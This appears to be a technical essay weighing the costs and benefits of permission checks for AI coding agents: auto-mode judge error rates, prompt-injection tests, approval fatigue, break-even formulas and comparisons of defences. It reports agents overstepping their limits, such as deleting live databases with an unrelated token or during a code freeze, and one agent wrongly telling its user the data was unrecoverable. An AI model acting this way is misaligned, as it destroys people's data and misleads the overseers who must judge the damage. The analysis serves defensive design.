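The figure comes from Anthropic's staff and projects, and a team whose work depends on many outside services would probably save less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. A sandboxed command can still delete the project the agent is working on, because the project folder is inside the sandbox.

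### Auto mode and its two kinds of error

In auto mode, a judge model answers permission requests instead of the user. New sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026, and recent versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan. Claude Code still applies explicit rules first, but sets aside very broad allow rules because they would let commands skip the judge. Reading and most edits inside the project need no review. The judge reviews the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network operations.

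In the version Anthropic described in March, the judge works in two stages. A fast stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons about that action and makes the final decision. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, because either could contain text that misleads it.

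The judge can block a harmless action (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
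| 10,000 real calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The judge missed nine of 52 overreaching actions, or 17 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the judge may do better or worse on it.

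A wrongful block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

About 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the judge is useful, but false positives alone could produce that figure. If each reviewed call has a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, a session with 26 reviewed calls has a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. Without knowing how many of Gusto's blocks were correct, nobody can tell how much harm they prevented.

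The miss rate was lower in later tests, though these used different material. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the judge missed 12 per cent of them. After Anthropic improved the judge, it missed 7 per cent.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each:

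| Agent and model | Attack success rate without the check (%) | With the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03 | 5.83 |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so this test shows little about what auto mode adds. In Codex, the check reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so they may already be out of date.

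### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

This worry has a long history. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which people paid little attention to the permissions that Android apps requested and often didn't understand them. Research on browser warnings and security dialogs found that their design affects how people respond, and that repeated exposure can reduce attention, an effect called habituation. Earlier research on automated equipment describes alarm fatigue, in which operators learn to ignore frequent alarms.

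But an approval rate of 97 per cent is also what a careful user would produce if nearly all requests were harmless. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and two groups of users:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 100 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 97 |
| Careless users | 14 of 100 | 286 of 9,900 | 97 |

The approval rate is the same for both groups, although the careless users let 86 dangerous actions through and the careful users let none through. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or newer models may propose fewer unwanted actions.

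Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything they are shown. The comparison isn't fair, though, because people can reject a safe plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

Asking users gives somewhat better evidence. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to produce more careful approval. These answers may not show carelessness, because it can be sensible to approve a familiar test command without close review.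 The sample also isn't representative of developers in general.

### Planted dangerous commands

To tell careful users from careless ones, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous. The simplest way is to plant some dangerous requests and count how many users refuse them. The researcher should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a user who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.

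Anthropic published such a study in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

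| Result for the planted command | Number of testers' sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent and auto mode 89 per cent. The testers' high approval rate was clearly due in part to carelessness. A second look by the same people would have added little, since they had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

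People also blocked fewer of the planted commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but so would a difference in who saw the later prompts. Testers who click quickly see more prompts in the same time, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been more careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the position of the planted command.

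The testers worked in a prepared environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. Programmers on their own machines have more to lose and may read the prompts more closely. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, and it has an interest in the result because the study supports a change to its own product. An independent repetition with programmers working on their own projects would be very useful.

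Salerno and colleagues describe a smaller experiment by Yan with similar results, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. Writing rules in advance therefore may not prevent inattentive approval.

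Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

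In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully. To beat auto mode on the 52 real cases, such a reviewer would have to catch more than 83 per cent of the dangerous actions. The company still recommends human review for important changes to production systems.

Salerno and colleagues also conclude from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that a permission system shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Somebody who has approved `npm test` 20 times may choose "Don't ask again" only because they are tired of the question, and that choice creates a permanent grant.

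### Waiting at the screen and overnight

Anthropic doesn't publish a measured value for w, the answering time in the formula for added time, so the following figures are illustrative.

Suppose a task has 100 tool calls, and 40 of them trigger a permission prompt in Manual mode. If the programmer watches the screen and answers each prompt in ten seconds, the prompts add almost seven minutes. If a sandbox removes 84 per cent of the prompts, about six remain and the delay falls to roughly a minute. Without the sandbox, if the programmer is working in another window and takes two minutes to notice each prompt, the original 40 prompts add 80 minutes.

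The model judges in the research systems took 1.2 to 3.3 seconds per decision, so they would take 48 to 132 seconds to check the same 40 calls. Auto mode may be faster, since most of its decisions need only one token. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a possible small effect on delay and cost but gives no figures.

Suppose the programmer starts the task at six in the evening and goes home. The agent works for ten minutes, asks its first question, and waits 13 hours and 50 minutes until someone answers it at eight the next morning. It may then ask another question within a minute.

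For the person at the screen, each question removed saves the same ten seconds. Overnight, a single question is enough to stop the work, so what matters is the chance of having none at all. If each call independently has a chance h of causing a question, the chance that n calls run without one is

(1 − h)^n

| Set-up | Questions per 100 calls | Delay with the user at the screen | Chance of finishing overnight without a question |
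|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | 40 | 6 min 40 s | practically zero |
| Manual mode with a sandbox | 6.4 | 64 s | about 0.1% |
| One question per 1,000 calls | 0.1 | 1 s | about 90% |

The sandbox saves a programmer at the screen more than five minutes but barely helps one who has gone home, because the agent would still stop at about the sixteenth call on average. In practice, prompts tend to come in clusters, so the chance of finishing without one is somewhat higher than the table suggests, but an overnight task still needs a way to continue without an answer.

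Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is an average, and an interactive session in auto mode can still stall overnight if the judge blocks three actions in a row and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

Anthropic's current documentation describes several ways to avoid or limit the wait for a user's answer in Claude Code. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses every call that would have led to a question, and the agent carries on with what the user approved in advance. In runs started from a script, it also refuses such calls unless a rule or another program approves them. In auto mode, if a question in the terminal about deleting a critical folder goes unanswered for two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. After three such timeouts, it refuses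 further commands of this kind immediately, so these questions delay the task by at most six minutes when the user is absent.

Refusing unapproved commands by default avoids the delay but risks leaving the work unfinished. If the agent needs one command that nobody approved, the programmer may return to find that it stopped making progress soon after they left. To prevent this, the programmer has to work out the necessary permissions before leaving, which also takes time. The remaining option is to bypass permissions completely, which Anthropic recommends only inside an isolated container or virtual machine without internet access, where the agent can't damage the host computer.

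## Comparing the costs with the harm prevented

The seven systems differ most in how much time they add and how many ordinary tasks they stop agents from completing. An asterisk in the table marks a figure that can't be compared with the rest of its column because it rests on assumptions or comes from a different kind of test.

| System | What decides | Added time for 100 calls | Code or policy to write | Loss of clean utility | What has to keep running |
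|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Ordinary code | 0.015 s | A grant for every tool, plus rules on combinations | 7.2 points (GPT-5.4) | Policy engine, gateway, revocation data |
| Zanzibar | A central store | 0.3 s | About 500 lines of configuration per service | No figure | A database with copies in many places |
| OAuth in MCP | The user once, then the tool server | 0.4 s* at set-up, plus the sign-in | Client registrations and scopes | No figure | Authorization server, token storage, renewals |
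| TACIT | The Scala compiler | 10 to 22 s* | About 1,000 lines of shared library and a few hundred per set of tools | Between 3.7 points gained and 1.7 lost* | Compiler, library, sandbox |
| CaMeL | An interpreter that tracks data | 75 s per short task* | Policies for tools and lists of permitted readers | 23.2 points (Qwen3-max) | Interpreter and two models |
| ToolFence | Ordinary code, then a model judge | 4 s per short task* | A list of tools and their sensitive arguments | 2.0 points (Qwen3-max) | Ledger of grants and a judge model |
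| Claude Code, Manual mode | The user | About 7 minutes* | Optional rules | No figure | Somebody at the screen |

The losses for AgentCap, CaMeL and ToolFence were all measured on AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks. Only CaMeL and ToolFence ran with the same model on the same machines, so theirs is the fairest comparison in the table. The times for TACIT depend on an assumed writing speed, and the seven minutes for Claude Code is based on the assumption that a programmer answers 40 prompts in ten seconds each.

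Measurements of the same system can differ. Li and colleagues timed CaMeL at 81.7 seconds per task, while Sequeira and Iqbal got 26.6 seconds on a mix of AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. The measured loss of ordinary work also depends on the choice of tasks. In Sequeira and Iqbal's tests, Progent succeeded on 93.7 per cent of harmless runs from those two suites and 69.2 per cent from their own larger collection. That 24-point gap is bigger than most differences between systems in the table, so an operator should treat the published losses as rough and repeat the test on real tasks.

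### The delay for 100 calls

The formula for added time, n × (c + m·j + h·w), gives very different results depending on who answers. For 100 calls in sequence:

- AgentCap's token check alone takes 100 × 0.000147 s, or about 0.015 seconds.
- If 3.1 per cent of calls go to a judge that takes 1.2 seconds, as in Agent-Sentry, the judge adds about 3.7 seconds.
- If 5 per cent of calls wait 20 seconds for a person, the waiting adds 100 seconds. Both of these inputs are assumptions.

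If the agent's own model takes one second per call, the task lasts 100 seconds without any check. The token check adds 0.015 per cent to that time, the judge adds 3.7 per cent, and the check by a person doubles it.

If Agent-Sentry used its hand-written patterns instead of its trained classifier, the judge would add 37 seconds. Having the judge check every call would take 120 seconds, slightly longer than asking a person about five of them.

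Some evidence suggests that waiting for human approval reduces output as well as causing delay. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). But programmers choose whether to use auto mode, and those who do may have been more productive anyway.

### A break-even rule

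A check pays for itself when the harm it prevents is worth more than everything it costs. Per task, that means

f × a × L > D + u × V + E

Here f is the share of tasks in which the agent faces an attack, a is the reduction in the attack success rate, and L is the loss from one successful attack. On the cost side, D is the cost of the delay, u is the share of legitimate tasks that fail because of the check, V is the value of a task, and E is the engineering cost divided by the number of tasks.

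Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's results with GPT-5.4 supply two of these numbers. AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.23 per cent to zero, and clean utility fell by 7.2 points. Suppose a successful attack costs 100 times the value of a task, and leave out delay and engineering for now. The break-even attack frequency is then

f = 0.072 / (0.3323 × 100) ≈ 0.0022

or an attack in about 0.22 per cent of tasks, which is one in 460.

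Out of 100,000 tasks, AgentCap makes about 7,200 fail. At the break-even frequency, about 217 of the tasks contain an attack, and about 72 of those attacks would succeed without AgentCap. Each successful theft does as much harm as losing 100 tasks, so the total harm is also equal to losing about 7,200 tasks. AgentCap is worth having only if attacks are more frequent than this.

The answer depends heavily on L. The next table gives the break-even attack frequency for three values of L, still without delay or engineering.

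| System and model | L = 10 tasks | L = 100 tasks | L = 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 2.2% | 0.22% | 0.022% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 0.76% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 0.94% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | 10.9% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

In this test, CaMeL and ToolFence both cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 21.2 per cent to zero. But CaMeL fails at many more ordinary tasks, so attacks have to be more than ten times as frequent to justify using it as to justify using ToolFence.

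Delay widens the gap if somebody is waiting. If a task is worth $2 and a waiting employee costs one cent a second, or $36 an hour, ToolFence's four-second delay costs 4 cents and CaMeL's 75-second delay costs 75 cents. With L at 100 tasks, or $200, ToolFence's break-even rises from 0.09 to 0.19 per cent and CaMeL's from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. AgentCap's delay is too small to change its break-even. For a task that runs overnight, D is close to zero and the figures in the table still apply.

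### What the calculation assumes

I think attack frequency is the weakest input to this comparison. AgentDojo measures how often attacks work once the agent has read them, not how often they arrive. An agent that reads mail from strangers will meet more attacks than one that only queries the company's own stock records. An attacker who gets money out of a payment assistant will also try again, so a frequency measured in a month with few attacks can be badly out of date a month later.

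The reduction in successful attacks is uncertain too. If injections tailored to AgentCap's rules succeeded half as often as they would against an undefended agent, the reduction, *a*, would be 16.6 points and the break-even would double to about 0.43 per cent.

A permission check prevents less harm when the model already resists attacks by itself. In Trajectory Labs' tests, recent Claude models without a check carried out 0.09 per cent of attacks. If AgentCap stopped all of those and still lowered clean utility by 7.2 points, then even with L at 1,000 tasks, about 8 per cent of tasks would have to include an attack for the harm prevented to equal the utility lost. This is only an illustration, because the two tests used different attacks, but an operator who changes models should redo the calculation.

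The loss of 7.2 points is seven tasks in a single run. With L at 100, the break-even would be 0.09 per cent if a second run lost three tasks and 0.43 per cent if it lost 14. Sequeira and Iqbal also criticise AgentDojo's prompts for leaving details such as the payee to whatever the agent reads in a file. They think a real user would more often give the account number and leave only the amount to the file. A check on where the payee came from would then block fewer legitimate payments than it does in the test.

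The rule also counts a failed task as a loss of V. That's too much if the user can do the job by hand in a minute, and too little if the agent stops halfway and somebody has to clean up.

Finally, L is an average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, notes that people use agents for work as different as sorting email and cyber espionage, so no single multiple fits every use. Even within one company, 99 successful attacks might cost almost nothing and the hundredth might empty the company's bank account. A company that couldn't survive the hundredth should use the check even well below the break-even frequency, because the break-even rule treats one ruinous loss as equal to many small losses with the same total.

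### Engineering cost at low and high volume

Writing and maintaining a policy costs about the same whether the agent performs a thousand tasks a year or a million. None of AgentCap's published results includes the hours it took, so assume $20,000 a year. With a task worth $2, L at $200 and AgentCap's results with GPT-5.4, the break-even frequencies are:

| Tasks per year | Engineering cost per task | Attacks needed to break even |
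|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20.00 | 30% of tasks |
| 10,000 | $2.00 | 3.2% of tasks |
| 100,000 | $0.20 | 0.52% of tasks |
| 1,000,000 | $0.02 | 0.25% of tasks |

At about 140,000 tasks a year, engineering and blocked work cost the same per task. An operator with fewer tasks should look for a policy that is cheaper to write, even if it blocks somewhat more work. With more tasks, reducing wrongful refusals saves more money than reducing programmers' hours.

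For a small business with 1,000 tasks a year, writing its own AgentCap policy would pay off only if attacks occurred in almost a third of those tasks. The business could still benefit from a policy that a software vendor writes once for many customers, because the payoff then depends on the vendor's total number of tasks. This works best for tools that all the customers use in the same way, such as a common accounting program.

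### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

Two real incidents give some idea of L. In both, the agent made a mistake and no attacker was involved, so f here is the frequency of harmful mistakes, and AgentDojo's attack rates don't apply.

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

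The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, wrote that the company had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services). He did not know that it could also be used to delete stored data.

PocketOS's data was on the servers of Railway, a cloud company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token the agent used had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers. Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace, one project or a single environment within a project, but the page for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious. The agent sent a single web request, and Railway's API deleted the data immediately. If the same deletion had been made from Railway's dashboard, it could have been undone within 48 hours.

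A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, since it couldn't have reached the live database. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, and a company's real domains normally belong to its live system. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as restricting which projects and environments a program can reach. He mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications. A project token for the live environment might therefore also have deleted the database. PocketOS needed a grant that allowed only changes to domains.

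A check on Cursor's tool calls would have helped only if it examined the command closely. The agent made the deletion with an ordinary shell command that sent a web request, so a rule that allows shell commands would have let it through. Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it would have been simpler and more reliable.

Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete, although the OECD entry lists significant data loss. None of these accounts estimates the outage's cost. As a rough guide, if the staging task was worth an hour of a programmer's time and one person spent all 30 hours dealing with the outage, the mistake cost 30 times the task's value, not counting the rental businesses' losses. With those losses included, 100 times seems reasonable, and it could be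 much higher.

Choosing a narrower token takes little time compared with dealing with an outage. Suppose the choice takes ten extra minutes and an outage takes 30 hours of one person's work. Preventing one outage for every 180 tokens would then make up for the extra time.

### Replit, July 2025

The other incident is a clearer case for a narrower grant. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service creates software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his approval.

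The freeze was an instruction to the model. The agent still had permission to alter the live database, so nothing outside the model prevented it from doing so. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back, which made the loss far smaller than it first appeared.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work should never have been able to delete live data. Replit then began to separate the development database from the live one automatically. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying the aim was "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and the published application uses a separate one.

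With that separation, the same command would have destroyed only test records. A grant limited to the development database would have had the same effect, and the agent's task needed nothing broader. Neither remedy adds a check to each call. The separation protects live data only from what the agent does while it is working. Faulty code can still damage that data after someone publishes it, so the finished program still needs review.

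### Read-only access and disposable environments

Both incidents suggest that an operator can prevent a lot of harm without examining every call. The simplest way is to give the agent a login that can read but not write. The database enforces the restriction, so the operator has no policy to maintain beyond the login, and no deletion can succeed whatever the model does. An agent that answers questions about sales figures loses no clean utility under this restriction.

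An agent that has to change things cannot do its job with read-only access. One remedy is for the agent to plan with read-only access while a person or a more restricted program makes the changes. Masad announced a similar planning-only mode for Replit.

Read-only access also doesn't stop an agent from leaking confidential data. An agent that can read private files and open web pages can send a file's contents to whoever runs a site by including them in the web address it opens. An operator who relies on read-only access to protect confidential data also has to restrict outgoing connections.

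A disposable environment lets the agent write only to a copy. If the agent deletes everything in it, the operator can create a new copy and carry on. This requires storage, some computing time and work to keep the copy realistic enough to be useful. Replit gives its users such an environment automatically, so the extra effort for them is small.

PocketOS's separate staging environment didn't protect its live system, because the agent could reach a token for the live system. A copy of a system protects the original only if the copy contains no credentials for the original. Before relying on a copy, the operator should search it for tokens and passwords, including in files unrelated to the agent's task. A copy is also no use for actions that must happen in the real world, such as paying a supplier.

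### One grant for the whole session

A session-wide grant moves the decision to the start of the task. This saves almost no time if the check is as fast as AgentCap's. If a person has to decide, replacing five 20-second questions with one saves 80 seconds.

A broad grant also covers the attacker's calls. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried a system that limited only how long a grant lasted and how many calls it covered. It let eight calls through before the budget ran out, and such limits can't distinguish the user's calls from an attacker's. In the same scenario, AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls.

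Choosing the session's tools to fit the task does better against attacks but can make the agent fail more tasks. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-max with AgentDojo's tool filter, which removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need. The attack success rate fell from 21.2 to 1.5 per cent, but clean utility also fell, from 66.3 to 48.3 per cent. With L at 100 tasks, the filter breaks even when about 0.9 per cent of tasks are attacked, ten times the figure for ToolFence with the same model.

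A fixed list of approved recipients also forces a choice between stopping attacks and allowing legitimate work. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of lily.white@gmail.com, an address in AgentDojo's office tasks. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to write to Lily. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction tells the agent to email Lily the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if Lily is on the list, but leaving her off blocks the legitimate emails.

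A session grant works better if it specifies the operation and its limits for the task. "Pay these three suppliers, at most $500 in total" takes the user about as long to approve as "use the payment tool", and it excludes every other account. The user has to know the suppliers in advance, which is reasonable for a monthly payment run but less so for open-ended work.

### Checking only what can't be undone

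The break-even rule favours checks on actions with a high L, where an attack would do the most damage. If the damage costs twice the task's value to repair, AgentCap's results with GPT-5.4 imply a break-even of about 11 per cent of tasks. If the damage is 1,000 times the task's value, the break-even falls to 0.022 per cent. An operator can therefore leave easily reversible actions unchecked and concentrate checks on payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders.

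Human review becomes practical again when a person has to approve only the irreversible calls. Suppose two of an agent's 100 calls are irreversible. At 20 seconds each, reviewing those two takes 40 seconds, while reviewing all 100 takes 33 minutes. The reviewer is also likely to read two questions more carefully than a hundred. Anthropic's testers caught few planted commands after a long run of prompts.

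It is hard to decide which operations to list as irreversible. Deleting data on Railway was reversible from the dashboard but permanent through the programming interface, so the operation's name wasn't enough to classify it. Leaks need particular care. Reading a file changes nothing, but nobody can recall its contents once they have left the company. Any call that can send data outside should therefore count as irreversible, including many web requests that look like plain reading.

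An operator can also shorten the list by making more actions reversible. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, however it is requested, and delays the deletion of backups too. Its staged changes feature groups an agent's changes so that a person can review them together before any take effect. A delayed deletion would still have taken PocketOS's service down, but the company could have restored it as soon as somebody noticed, without waiting for Railway to recover the data.

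Holding deleted data takes up storage, and it is a nuisance when a customer has asked a company to erase something at once. Payments can have a waiting period as well, but this delays payment of urgent invoices. A grace period helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on Friday evening, the 48 hours are over by Sunday evening, before anybody is back at work, so the operator also needs an alert that reaches somebody at the weekend.
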